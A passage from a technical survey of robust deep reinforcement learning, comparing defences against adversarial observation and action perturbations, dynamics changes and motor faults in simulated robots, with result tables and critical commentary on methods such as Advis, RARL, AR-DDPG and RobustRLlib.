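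For neural networks, Schott and colleagues separate an attack's direction from its size. A learned network predicts the return for each size, and the attacker uses these predictions to choose a size at every step. With intermediate values of c, the agents withstood a wide range of attack sizes and kept their natural performance. They did better than agents trained with attacks of a fixed or random size.

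### Reusing ordinary episodes

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, train without an attacker, a second value network or additional episodes. Their method, Advis, appeared in September 2026. It estimates the attacked return from episodes in which nobody attacked:

1. For each recorded action, convex relaxation gives the lowest and highest probability that the policy could assign to it under any permitted false observation.
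2. Advis uses the lowest probability for actions that were better than average and the highest for the others.
3. It divides this probability by the one with which the agent originally chose the action, and multiplies these ratios along the episode. The product is the weight of the episode's return in the average.

Long episodes are a problem for this method. If an attack can make each good action 10% less likely, an episode of 20 good actions has a weight of 0.9²⁰ = 0.12, but one of 200 has a weight below one in a billion. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each episode and raise ε gradually during training. The second step assumes a separate worst case for each action, so the probabilities needn't add up to 1 and may not match any real policy. The estimate is therefore better understood as a training signal than as a measurement of the attacked return, although the paper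 describes some of its estimators as unbiased.

The evaluation by Andam and colleagues may matter more than their method. A learned attacker has its own settings, such as its learning rate, and they tried 432 combinations for PA-AD against six defences. The most damaging 5% of combinations for one defence overlapped little with those for another. Tuning an attacker on one agent and reusing it on another can therefore make the second agent look more robust than it is. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers against every agent, compared with between 30 and 216 in the earlier work they cite.

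### Setting the penalty during training

A second September 2026 paper by the same three authors, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, explains why defences work better in combination. For both RadialRL and WocaR-RL, they prove a bound of the form

natural value − attacked value ≤ (the method's own training term) + constant × (average change in behaviour under attack).

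The last term is the smoothness penalty of SA-PPO, so a method that omits it controls only part of the bound. They also correct the constant in Zhang and colleagues' original bound from 19,802 to 20,000, for γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 in absolute value.

Developers normally choose the weight of the penalty by trial and error and then keep it fixed. Andam and colleagues instead set a tolerance, such as a 20% loss under attack, and adjust the weight w during training:

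w ← max(0, w + step size × (estimated loss − tolerated loss)).

The weight rises while the agent is too fragile and falls once it is robust enough. RaC-SA estimates the loss from the smoothness penalty, and RaC-Radial adds RadialRL's term.

Both papers used the same number of attackers and report the same scores for the methods they share, so their results fit in one table. Each cell again gives the natural return followed by the attacked return.

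| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RadialRL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
| RadialRL with penalty | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
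| WocaR-RL with penalty | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

WocaR-RL alone had almost no robustness, and adding the penalty raised its return under attack by more than 4,000 in two of the three tasks. No method was best in every task. Advis beat every standalone method, but in the tasks other than Hopper it lost to most of the combinations.

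The tolerance is a tuning parameter and does not guarantee a limit on the return lost under attack. RaC-Radial, trained with a tolerance of 20%, lost 37% of its return under attack in HalfCheetah and 43% in Hopper. RaC-SA, trained with a tolerance of 50%, lost only 4% in HalfCheetah. Losses can exceed or fall short of the tolerance because the algorithm estimates the bound from samples and rescales the penalty's gradient.

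The scores also make the attacks look less harmful than a plain average would, because both papers report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the episodes. If an attack made a robot fall in one episode out of five and did not affect the others, the interquartile mean would barely change.

### Attackers with other goals, and regret as a target

These attacks all aim to lower the agent's return, but a real attacker may want the agent to do something specific, such as deliver parcels to the wrong bay. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2026) build such an attack by imitation learning from demonstrations of the target behaviour. The attack needs only limited access to the agent's policy.

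Yamabe and colleagues prove that a policy's sensitivity to false observations matters most early in the episode. A robot that turns into the wrong aisle at the first junction stays off course for longer than one that does so at the last. Their defence, time-discounted regularization, therefore penalizes sensitivity more heavily at early steps, and it improved robustness while preserving task performance. They describe it as the first defence designed for attacks that steer an agent's behaviour. A high return under attack doesn't show that an agent resists such steering, since an attacker can send a robot to the wrong place while barely reducing its reward. An action certificate covers both steering attacks and attacks that aim to lower reward, because it rules out any change of action.

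Other defences try to reduce a form of regret, the gap between the returns without and with an attack. Like the smoothness penalty, this gap can't replace the ordinary objective. Belaire and colleagues' 2025 method, adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE), trains two additional networks, one to estimate the gap and one to predict rewards in the states near the observed one. Andam and colleagues left ACoE out of their comparison of Advis with other methods because it had not converged after 2 million steps. Two of the three training objectives they tried for Advis also penalize this gap, and neither was consistently better than maximizing only the estimated return under attack.

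A belief-based defence would track how likely each possible true state is, given the readings so far. ATLA's memory lets an agent learn something similar, but no experiment described here tests whether an explicit belief works better.

### Why scores from different papers disagree

Across the experiments, adding the smoothness penalty usually raises a method's return under attack, including for ATLA, RadialRL and WocaR-RL. The experiments also show that the strongest available attacker isn't the best one to train against. VALT softens the attacker, BARPO gives it a different objective, and reward-preserving attacks limit the size of the attack. All three produced agents that did better than those trained against a harsher or less adaptable attacker.

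The scores themselves are much harder to compare. Four groups of tests cover PPO with the smoothness penalty at the same nominal budgets:

| Source of the test | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA experiments, 2021 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 |
| VALT experiments, 2025 | 5,613 / 2,839 | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 |
| BARPO experiments, 2026 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 |
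| Advis experiments, 2026 | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |

Returns under attack in Walker2d range from 281 to 2,908, and much of the difference can come from the attacker. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, the agent with the return of 281 got that score against attackers trained with SAC, but it kept at least 3,967 against attackers trained with PPO. It would have looked almost immune if they had tested it only against the PPO attackers.

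The agents also differ. Nakanishi and colleagues used versions with memory where the published code offered them. The 2021, 2025 and BARPO results come from the median of several training runs, whereas Andam and colleagues searched for the settings with the best return under attack. Andam and colleagues also used a newer version of the simulator. They found an error in the noisy gradient search in older code for the smoothness penalty. Later projects had copied this error, so some published baselines may be weaker than correct implementations of the same methods.

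The SA-DDPG tests in Ant used an attack budget of ε = 0.2, while later work used 0.15. Even equal budgets can allow different physical errors, because ε applies to normalized observations and its physical size depends on how they were scaled. If each agent's observations are scaled by its own experience, a robot that moves at widely varying speeds faces larger errors in metres per second than one that barely moves, at the same ε.

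## Experiments with perturbed actions and forces

In the previous section's experiments, the motors always carried out the agent's command. Researchers who disturb the motion itself often test the trained agent without an adversary, on a heavier robot or a more slippery floor than in training. Such tests are better evidence of how the agent handles deployment shifts than an attack is.

### A second agent that pushes the first

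In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) started from the idea that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, it pushes back harder on a robot's feet. Their method, RARL, trains a second network, the adversary, to push the robot at fixed points with forces of limited size. The agent and the adversary take turns learning, each while the other is frozen. The adversary pushes the foot in Hopper, the torso and both feet in HalfCheetah, and the middle of a pole balanced on a cart in InvertedPendulum.

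The adversary could instead have shared the robot's controls, which Pinto and colleagues compare to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. They preferred outside forces because such forces can do things the agent can't. The pendulum agent can push only the cart, while the adversary pushes the pole directly. When Hopper is in the air, its motors can't change the path of its centre of mass, but a push on its foot can. A force adversary can therefore produce unmatched disturbances, which lie outside every PR-MDP and NR-MDP. But it can't reproduce everything an action adversary can do. For example, a push on an airborne foot can't reproduce the effect of a weak knee motor, because the push changes the momentum of the whole robot, while the motor only changes how parts of the leg move relative to each other.

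For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents with RARL and 50 with TRPO, an ordinary algorithm similar to PPO. These are the returns of the best agents when nothing disturbs them:

| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL's best agent gained 7% in HalfCheetah and 8% in Walker2d, but nothing in the other tasks. RARL's average over all 50 agents was higher in every task except the pendulum, which both methods solved. So in Swimmer and Hopper, the adversary made poor training runs rarer without improving the best ones.

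Pinto and colleagues then changed the torso's mass or the ground's friction without retraining. RARL agents kept clearly more of their return, including under most combinations of the two changes in Hopper and HalfCheetah. Hopper's adversary may help explain the friction result. It pushed against gravity whenever the foot touched the ground, which reduces friction, so the agent had in effect trained on a slippery floor. The mass result is harder to explain this way, because a heavier torso adds weight at the torso, and Hopper's adversary could push only the foot.

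### An adversary that shares the agent's controls

Tessler and colleagues tested the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP with AR-DDPG, which uses three networks. An actor and an adversary each choose one action per state, and a shared critic estimates the value Q of the action that the environment receives. If a step gives reward r and leads to state s′, where the actor would choose a′ and the adversary b′, the critic learns to predict

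- r + γ [(1 − α) Q(s′, a′) + α Q(s′, b′)] in the PR version, and
- r + γ Q(s′, (1 − α)a′ + αb′) in the NR version.

The actor then shifts its actions to raise Q, and the adversary shifts its own to lower it.

Tessler and colleagues tuned the method on Hopper, trying five values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, between 2 and 20 actor updates per adversary update, and three ways of exploring. They trained five agents per setting and tested each for 100 episodes without an adversary, using robot masses not seen in training. The PR version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The NR version was often competitive but showed no clear relation to α, and small changes in its settings could alter its results radically. They chose α = 0.1 for both versions, with ten actor updates per adversary update for PR and one for NR.

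They then used these settings in other MuJoCo tasks. In one test, at each step, a random action replaced the agent's with some probability, and in another the robot's mass changed. Both robust versions of DDPG beat the ordinary one in most tasks, even when nothing disturbed the agent.

The exception was InvertedPendulum, where the PR version did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit the pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole. The second explanation is plausible, because with α = 0.1 the adversary controls two steps in a row about ten times in a 1,000-step episode. If two hard pushes in the wrong direction topple the pole, hardly any training episode would run to its full length. Repeating the test with a smaller α would show whether this was the cause.

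### Two results that the theory did not predict

In a PR-MDP, the agent's value is the same whichever player commits first. To test whether this holds for neural networks, Tessler and colleagues gave the adversary more updates than the actor instead of fewer, and the agent did worse. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about exact solutions. The agent may have done worse because the actor had fewer updates. The total amount of training stayed the same, so the actor had about a tenth as many updates if the ratio went from 10:1 to 1:10. Tessler and colleagues also suggest that a well-trained adversary may drive the pair towards a poor solution sooner. This is plausible given Li and colleagues' later account of observation attacks, in which training gets stuck at low-return policies. A test with equal numbers of actor updates could separate the two explanations.

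The other surprising result was that the PR version beat the NR version on Hopper with changed masses. By the earlier calculation, an NR-MDP with α = 0.1 can cover a robot up to 25% heavier under favourable conditions, while a PR-MDP covers no lasting change in mass.

Tuning may explain part of this. Tessler and colleagues chose their settings by how well agents did on Hopper with unseen masses, so the Hopper result is not an independent test. The PR version was also much easier to tune, and in some other tasks it did not beat the NR version. The algorithm that AR-DDPG follows has a convergence proof only for the PR-MDP, so the NR agents may have ended up further from their own optimum. But there is also reason to expect some real benefit, because an agent trained with takeovers learns to avoid states in which one wrong action does a lot of harm. In Hopper those are states close to a fall,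 and avoiding them is also safer when the robot's mass differs from the one in training.

The gains without any disturbance need a different explanation. Tessler and colleagues propose that action robustness acts as implicit regularization, discouraging policies that fit the training conditions too closely. The main alternative is exploration, since an adversary takes the agent to states it would not otherwise visit. To separate the two, they let the actor alone control the robot during training, while the updates still assumed an adversary. The NR version kept most of its gain, which supports the regularization explanation. The PR version needed both the robust updates and the adversary's interference to keep its gain. It had also beaten the baseline without added exploration noise, so exploration seems to matter for this version. Another possible reason it needed the interference is that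 without takeovers, the critic must estimate the value of the adversary's actions without data on their results.

### Changing the adversary's share during training

Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, examined the drawbacks of a fixed α. In an NR-MDP with α = 0.2, agents lost much of their natural return in Hopper and HalfCheetah, but were more robust to changed masses in most tasks. With α = 0.01, they kept their natural return but gained less robustness.

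A2P-SAC adjusts the adversary's share of the blended action, α, during training by comparing the distance between the agent's and adversary's actions with a moving average of past distances. The paper's description of this adjustment contradicts its formulas. In the description, the attack weakens when the two actions are close, but in the formulas the adversary's share rises. The formulas make more sense, because the blend moves the agent's action by α times the distance. At α = 0.1, a distance of 2 moves the action by 0.2. If the distance shrinks to 1, α has to rise to 0.2 to move the action by the same amount.

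Liu, Kuang and Wang started with a share of 0.1 in four MuJoCo tasks and tested the agents under 121 combinations of mass and friction per task. A2P-SAC's natural return was close to that of ordinary SAC in most tasks. When mass and friction were changed, it did better than both SAC and a version with a fixed share, most clearly in Hopper and Walker.

They also attacked the observations of their Hopper agents, which tests whether training against one kind of adversary helps against another. With the best setting of the moving average, the return fell only from 3,043 to 2,621. The test had no ordinary SAC agent for comparison, and Nakanishi and colleagues later found ordinary SAC already robust to such attacks in Hopper. One of the other settings may provide the missing comparison. When the weight on past distances is 1, the formulas keep the moving average at its starting value of 0. Every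 distance then exceeds the average, so the adversary's share can only fall and training eventually becomes ordinary SAC. This agent's return was 2,972 without an attack and 2,566 with one, almost the same as with the best setting. The adversary may therefore have contributed little to the robustness against false observations.

### Finding the worst action without an adversary network

Two later methods estimate the worst disturbance directly from a critic. Nie and colleagues train one critic in the ordinary way and a second with their worst-case update. The agent then improves a weighted average of the two values, with 40% to 60% of the weight on the ordinary one. When the gradients of the two objectives conflict, a step called gradient surgery removes from each the part that opposes the other.

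They applied this to PPO and to TD3, an improved form of DDPG. The table shows the TD3 agents' natural return and their return under the strongest of four attacks. That attack uses a worst-case critic trained separately for each frozen agent. For the PR and NR agents, each number is the better of the two versions' results.

| Training | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
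| Ordinary TD3 | 5,548 / 719 | 3,953 / 740 | 3,155 / 621 | 9,745 / 2,941 |
| TD3 with random action noise | 5,330 / 2,130 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,887 / 778 | 11,167 / 2,902 |
| PR or NR adversary | 705 / 56 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 2,865 / 806 | 1,461 / 676 |
| Worst-case critic, no gradient surgery | 5,587 / 2,127 | 4,227 / 1,068 | 3,073 / 812 | 10,458 / 2,954 |
| Worst-case critic with gradient surgery | 6,228 / 2,853 | 4,725 / 1,172 | 3,618 / 914 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

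The full method was best in every task, with and without the attack. But without gradient surgery, its return under attack was within 5% of what random noise achieved in all four tasks. The worst-case critic was more useful on its own against a weaker attack that used an ordinary critic, where it scored 4,565 in Ant compared with 3,283 for random noise. All the attacks in these tests changed the agent's actions, so it isn't clear whether the same ranking would hold on robots with a different mass.

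In HalfCheetah, random noise also raised TD3's natural return from 9,745 to 11,167, but lowered it in the other three tasks. A gain in natural return is therefore weak evidence that an adversary was necessary.

The scores in the third row are far below those of ordinary TD3 in Ant and HalfCheetah, whereas Tessler and colleagues found that both versions usually improved on ordinary training. Their baseline was DDPG, which is generally weaker than TD3 and so may have been easier to improve on. If Nie and colleagues built the PR and NR agents on DDPG, that explains part of the gap. Nie and colleagues also tuned the size of the disturbance for their own method in each task.

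*Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization* (Kim and Shibuya, 2026) introduces EAR-DDPG, which keeps the NR-MDP but replaces its adversary with the search over corner actions described earlier. The derivation treats the critic as roughly convex near an interior optimum, but the corner result needs it to be concave there, which is the shape one would expect around the agent's best action.

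The experiment provides stronger support for the shortcut than the derivation does. On Hopper with α = 0.1, EAR-DDPG took 3.69 seconds per 1,000 training steps, compared with 6.54 for AR-DDPG with equal numbers of actor and adversary updates. Over a million steps, that reduces training time from about 1.8 hours to about 1 hour. The two methods were almost equally robust when the body mass ranged from 0.1 to 2.1 times its normal value. AR-DDPG with ten actor updates per adversary update was about as fast as EAR-DDPG, at 3.67 seconds, but Kim and Shibuya note that updating the adversary less often typically makes the agent less robust. They tested only Hopper, where the search takes little computation because the robot has just three motors.

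### Preparing a pretrained robot for faulty motors

A developer who does not want to train a robot from scratch with failing motors may turn to offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from recorded data without new trials. Offline methods usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, point out that this penalty conflicts with robustness to motor faults. A robot with a weak motor may need stronger commands than any in the recordings, which contain no faults to learn from.

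The policies were first trained on recordings of expert behaviour, then fine-tuned in a simulator for a million steps without the penalty. During fine-tuning, a fault multiplied each motor command by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 in Hopper and HalfCheetah, and between 0.5 and 1.5 in Ant. An evolutionary search had already found combinations of factors especially harmful to the pretrained policy. The fault applied with probability 0.5 in Hopper and 0.1 in the other tasks during fine-tuning, and at every step in the tests.

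In the table, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Each cell gives the score without faults, followed by the score under the worst faults found.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111.1 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 12.1 | 119.9 / −21.0 |
| From scratch with worst faults | 80.9 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 24.0 |
| Fine-tuned without faults | 88.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 32.9 |
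| Fine-tuned with random faults | 102.5 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 56.2 |
| Fine-tuned with worst faults | 84.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 91.6 |

Fine-tuning with the worst faults gave the highest score under such faults in every task. Its advantage over fine-tuning with random faults was large in Hopper and Ant but less than 4 points in HalfCheetah. When the test faults were random, agents fine-tuned with random faults did better in all three tasks, scoring 95.8 against 89.3 in Hopper, for example. A developer who expects ordinary wear may therefore do better with random faults. The comparison with training from scratch is less informative because those agents had no expert recordings and performed poorly in HalfCheetah and Ant even without faults.

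Ayabe and colleagues also let the probability of a fault rise when the agent's score improved and fall when it declined. In Ant, after three million steps, these agents scored 118.5 under the worst faults and 130.8 without faults. Agents trained with a steadily rising probability scored about the same under faults, 117.7, but only 123.7 without them. The difference without faults was larger in Hopper, where the score-based schedule reached 97.5 and the steady increase 76.5. A steady increase fills the agent's stored experience with faulty episodes, so it loses skills it needs when the motors work normally.

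The faults in these tests stay constant within an episode. Ayabe and colleagues say that their method doesn't directly cover delays or motors that reach their maximum force, because both change the dynamics in other ways.

### Reweighted simulators as an alternative to forces

In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) object to using a trained adversary as a stand-in for unknown dynamics. An adversary like RARL's covers only the disturbances it finds, so it may miss the worst dynamics. If it concentrates on extreme cases instead, training can become unstable or the agent too cautious.

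Their method, RAPO, starts from a robust MDP that limits the divergence between the new transition probabilities and those in training to κ. The lowest possible expected value of the next state is then

max over η > 0 of ( −(1/η) log E[exp(−η V(s′))] − κ/η ),

where E is the average over next states in training. A larger η gives bad outcomes more weight. Solving for the best η at every step would be slow, so a network learns to predict it. RAPO also runs several simulators with different physical parameters and draws the ones where the agent does badly more often. If the agent's value is 5 in one simulator and 4 in another, and the weights are proportional to exp(−value), the second gets 73% of the draws.

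The objection about gaps also applies to RAPO. Physics simulators of this kind are deterministic, so ten of them produce at most ten possible next states for an action. RAPO can make the worst of these more likely, but it can't add a state that none of the simulators produces, because the divergence would then be infinite. RARL's forces vary continuously and can reach states in between. Kim and Sreenath prove that their approximation approaches the ideal as the number of simulators grows, but only within the family of parameters that the developer chose to vary.

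The Walker2d experiments compared the methods by scaling the robot's mass, inertia, friction or motor torque to between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal. RAPO's returns were close to PPO's between 0.8 and 1.2 and much higher outside that range, where RARL was unstable. A harder test used a drone carrying a load on a flexible cable. The normal conditions had loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 metres, while the changed conditions had a load of 0.5 kg, a cable of 1 metre and random forces up to twice as strong. The comparison also included EPOpt, which trains on the simulators where the agent does worst.

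| Method | Crashes, changed conditions | Error, changed conditions (cm) | Error, normal conditions (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The errors leave out flights that ended in a crash, which makes the methods that crashed often look more accurate than they were. The crash rates are also uncertain. Kim and Sreenath report 20 test flights, but crash rates of 12% and 16% don't correspond to whole numbers of crashes in 20 flights. If RAPO did fly 20 times without crashing, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

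RARL crashed less often than ordinary PPO but more often than domain randomization. For a change in the load, training with different physical parameters seems to have prepared the policy better than training against forces. Variety alone doesn't explain RAPO's result, however. On Walker2d, Kim and Sreenath removed both of RAPO's parts, which left PPO training on an equally weighted mixture of simulators. This version lost more return outside the training range than any other they tried.

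## Comparative tests across kinds of change

Most of the experiments described so far tested agents under the kind of change they had trained for. A developer also needs to know whether an agent trained against false readings will cope with a weak motor, or one trained in many different buildings with a faulty sensor. This requires testing many agents under the same changes.

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues built RobustRLlib, a library of robust training methods, to compare such methods across kinds of change. Their main experiment tests 14 robust methods and six ordinary ones. None of the six earlier libraries and benchmarks they compare it with had evaluated more than four robust methods. They trained each method five times, froze the resulting policies and ran 20 episodes under each change. In most tasks, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert or another strong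 reference.

### How much robust training helped when the physics changed

The main experiment has 220 settings in walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks, sorted into four levels of severity. For the MuJoCo robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the harshest by 40%. Robust methods scored 10.3 points more than ordinary ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points more at the harshest. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew.

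This lead mostly reflects performance under physical changes, since 212 of the 220 settings alter the robot's body, its motors or its surroundings. In the other eight, an adversary alters the agent's actions in a maze, and none of the 220 changes the observations.

The lead also depends on the ordinary algorithms that the robust methods build on, since a robust method based on a strong algorithm will look good even if its robust part adds nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore compared methods with their own base algorithms where they could:

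| Kind of method | Methods compared | Gain over base algorithm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, aimed at observations or appearance | 3 | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.3 |
| Online, with varied physics or outside forces | 2 | 6.6 | 3.8 to 9.6 |
| Offline, with an observation adversary | 1 | 3.8 | 0.8 to 6.4 |
| Offline, with rewritten recordings | 1 | −0.1 | −2.7 to 2.1 |
| Offline, with learned models of the dynamics | 3 | 2.5 | −0.3 to 4.9 |

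The methods in the first row never trained on changed physics, and two of them are versions of ATLA, whose observation attacker can't generally imitate changed gravity or weaker motors. Yet the first row gained almost as much as the second, whose methods trained on changed physics or forces.

Longer training may explain part of this, because the two ATLA agents trained for about 5 million steps and PPO, their base algorithm, trained for 2 million. But the offline version of ATLA still gained 3.8 points over its base algorithm when both had a million updates. Training against false observations therefore seems to help a little when the physics changes, although the best-controlled evidence comes from a single method. This may be because a robot that can recover from a misread position can also recover when a heavier body or weaker motor leaves it somewhere unexpected.

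### Which method led under each kind of change

Chen and colleagues also changed one part of the interaction at a time. They tested changes to the scene itself on a door-opening task and all other changes in Hopper, the one-legged robot. The table shows which online method did best in Hopper and what changes it was exposed to in training.

| Change | Settings | Best online method | Changes met in training |
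|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, or attacks of up to 0.05 | ATLA-SA-PPO | False observations within 0.075 |
| Actions | Random noise, a constant offset of 0.05, or opposition of up to 0.2 | ATLA-SA-PPO | False observations within 0.075 |
| Dynamics | Weak or varying motors, pushes of 60 newtons, or random changes to the state | DR-SAC | Gravity, body shape and motor strength within 10% of normal |
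| Late execution | Commands up to 8 milliseconds late | DR-SAC | Gravity, body shape and motor strength within 10% of normal |

ATLA-SA-PPO combines ATLA with the smoothness penalty and a memory of 100 steps. Its lead in the observation tests is unsurprising, but some of those tests went beyond the perturbation limit used in its training. In one, the noise added to each number had a standard deviation of 0.10 on roughly the scale used in training, so about 45% of the errors were larger than the limit of 0.075.

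Its lead when actions are changed is harder to explain by what the training covered, because an observation adversary generally can't reproduce a motor offset. The extra training may have helped, and so may the memory, because an agent can infer a constant offset from its recent movements.

One of the action tests may also have favoured PPO, because it subtracts up to 0.2 from the command before the simulator clips it to the permitted range. A PPO policy can output 1.3, lose 0.2 and still get full power. SAC normally keeps its commands within the range, so it would lose some power.

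Chen and colleagues also list the kind of change each method is designed for, and neither ATLA-SA-PPO nor any method they compared it with is designed for changes to actions. The nearest is RARL, which trains against outside forces. In one task, where a robot arm reaches for a point, they replaced those forces with disturbed commands. They did not test the PR-MDP or NR-MDP methods of Tessler and colleagues, so the Hopper results can't show whether training against an action adversary would have done better.

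DR-SAC is SAC with domain randomization. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different method with the same abbreviation, Distributionally Robust Soft Actor-Critic, which learns offline against the worst transition probabilities within a limited divergence from an estimated model. RobustRLlib does not include this second method.

The domain-randomized agent trained with motors at 90% to 110% of normal strength, but the tests weakened them to 80%. It also never trained with a delay. Its lead therefore shows that training can help with changes it didn't cover. Some of the lead may come from SAC, because SAC and similar algorithms generally scored higher than PPO and algorithms like it in the walking tasks.

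RARL was at a disadvantage in the push tests. During training, its adversary could push Hopper's foot with at most 5 newtons, whereas the test pushes hit the torso with 60 newtons for 12 steps in a row.

The Hopper results support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the kind of change a method was designed for doesn't reliably predict which kind it handles best, but other methods could do best on a different robot or with different sizes of disturbance. Among the offline methods, the best performer also varied with the kind of change.

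### An action adversary tested on other changes

An older study, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022), compared ordinary and robust methods on balancing a pole on a cart and flying a simulated drone along a circle. One of the robust methods, RAP, trained the agent against a population of adversaries that disturbed its actions. Another, RARL, used a single adversary that tapped the pole.

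The table shows the average error in the pole task, so lower numbers are better. RAP's adversaries had a strength of 0.1 and RARL's had 0.5, the strength at which RARL performed best with taps and changed parts.

| Method | No disturbance | Noisy actions | Taps on the pole | Longer pole, heavier pole and cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.3 | 20.1 | 17.6 |
| RAP | 0.2 | 0.3 | 19.6 | 16.9 |
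| RARL | 3.0 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 5.8 |

RAP was not much better than PPO in any column. The coverage test predicts this for taps and changed parts, because a motor that moves only the cart can't reproduce either change. For noisy actions, RAP had little room to improve on PPO, which already handled them well.

RARL's errors under taps and changed parts were less than half of PPO's, which suggests that training against a force also helped when the machine itself changed. But RARL did not produce a usable controller. An error of 5.8 is still more than 25 times that of a well-balanced pole, and RARL did much worse than PPO when nothing disturbed it.

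Domain randomization did far better. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO with pole lengths between 0.1 and 3.0, where the normal length is 0.5, and with widely varying masses. They compared this agent with PPO trained only on the normal cart and pole:

| Training | No disturbance | Noisy observations and actions | Taps on the pole | Longer pole, heavier pole and cart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cart and pole | 0.18 | 2.53 | 20.6 | 17.3 |
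| Widely varied parts | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 0.18 |

The agent had not trained on noise or taps, but it handled both much better than the ordinary agent. Under taps, its error was about a fourteenth of the ordinary agent's. Its advantage was smaller when the pole's length and both masses were eight times normal, with an error of 3.6 compared with 6.9. Training with varied parts seems to have led to a generally safer way of balancing. When nothing changed, its error was slightly higher than the ordinary agent's.

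On the drone, domain randomization was no longer clearly better than other methods, and RAP and RARL beat PPO only under the kind of disturbance each had trained on. Glossop and colleagues suspect that the ranges for the drone's parameters needed more tuning. Their results show that training on one kind of change can help with others, but they don't show that it usually does.

Adding random noise during training was not a reliable substitute for an adversary. Training PPO and RAP with noisy observations on the pole task reduced their return almost to zero, and training with noisy actions brought no obvious gain. All the methods, including the ordinary ones, performed better under disturbed actions than under disturbed observations or outside forces.

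### Several changes at once

A real robot can face a worn motor, a delayed sensor and a slippery floor at once. Chen and colleagues tested such combinations on their strongest online method, ATLA-SA-PPO, and their strongest offline method, RORL. RORL learns from recorded data and trains its policy and value estimates to change little when an observation changes slightly.

The Hopper test took its parameter ranges from work on a humanoid robot. Friction varied from 0.38 to 1.06 times normal, and masses and motor strength varied by up to 19%. The test also added noise to motor commands, occasional pushes of 119 newtons, and delays of one or two control steps. In a second test, a robot arm pushed an object to a goal while the physics, sensor noise and control rate varied.

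With everything changed at once, both methods fell below half of their normal score, and the combined change hurt them more than any single change did. This is expected, since both are designed only for false observations. Even an agent with separate guarantees against sensor errors and motor errors would have no guarantee against both together, because it might recover from a false reading only if its motors can correct the mistake in time.

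Changed physics lowered scores the most in both tasks. In Hopper, a delay of only 8 to 16 milliseconds by itself cut the score by about two-thirds. A hopping robot's joint positions and speeds can change quickly, so even a delay this short may exceed an SA-MDP's perturbation budget. In the pushing task, moving the goal by 25 centimetres lowered the score by about a quarter.

These rankings depend partly on the sizes chosen for each change. In the pushing task, the mass of the arm's parts could range from 0.03 to 32 times normal, and the damping in its joints could rise to 1,800 times normal. Sensor noise of an eighth of the usual spread was unlikely to do more harm than that.

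### Rewards that hide unsafe behaviour

Tests on two more simulated robots, the Unitree G1 humanoid and a Franka arm opening a drawer, show that a good score under changed conditions can hide a serious weakness. Chen and colleagues compared PPO, PPO with domain randomization, ATLA-PPO and two methods that also limit unsafe behaviour.

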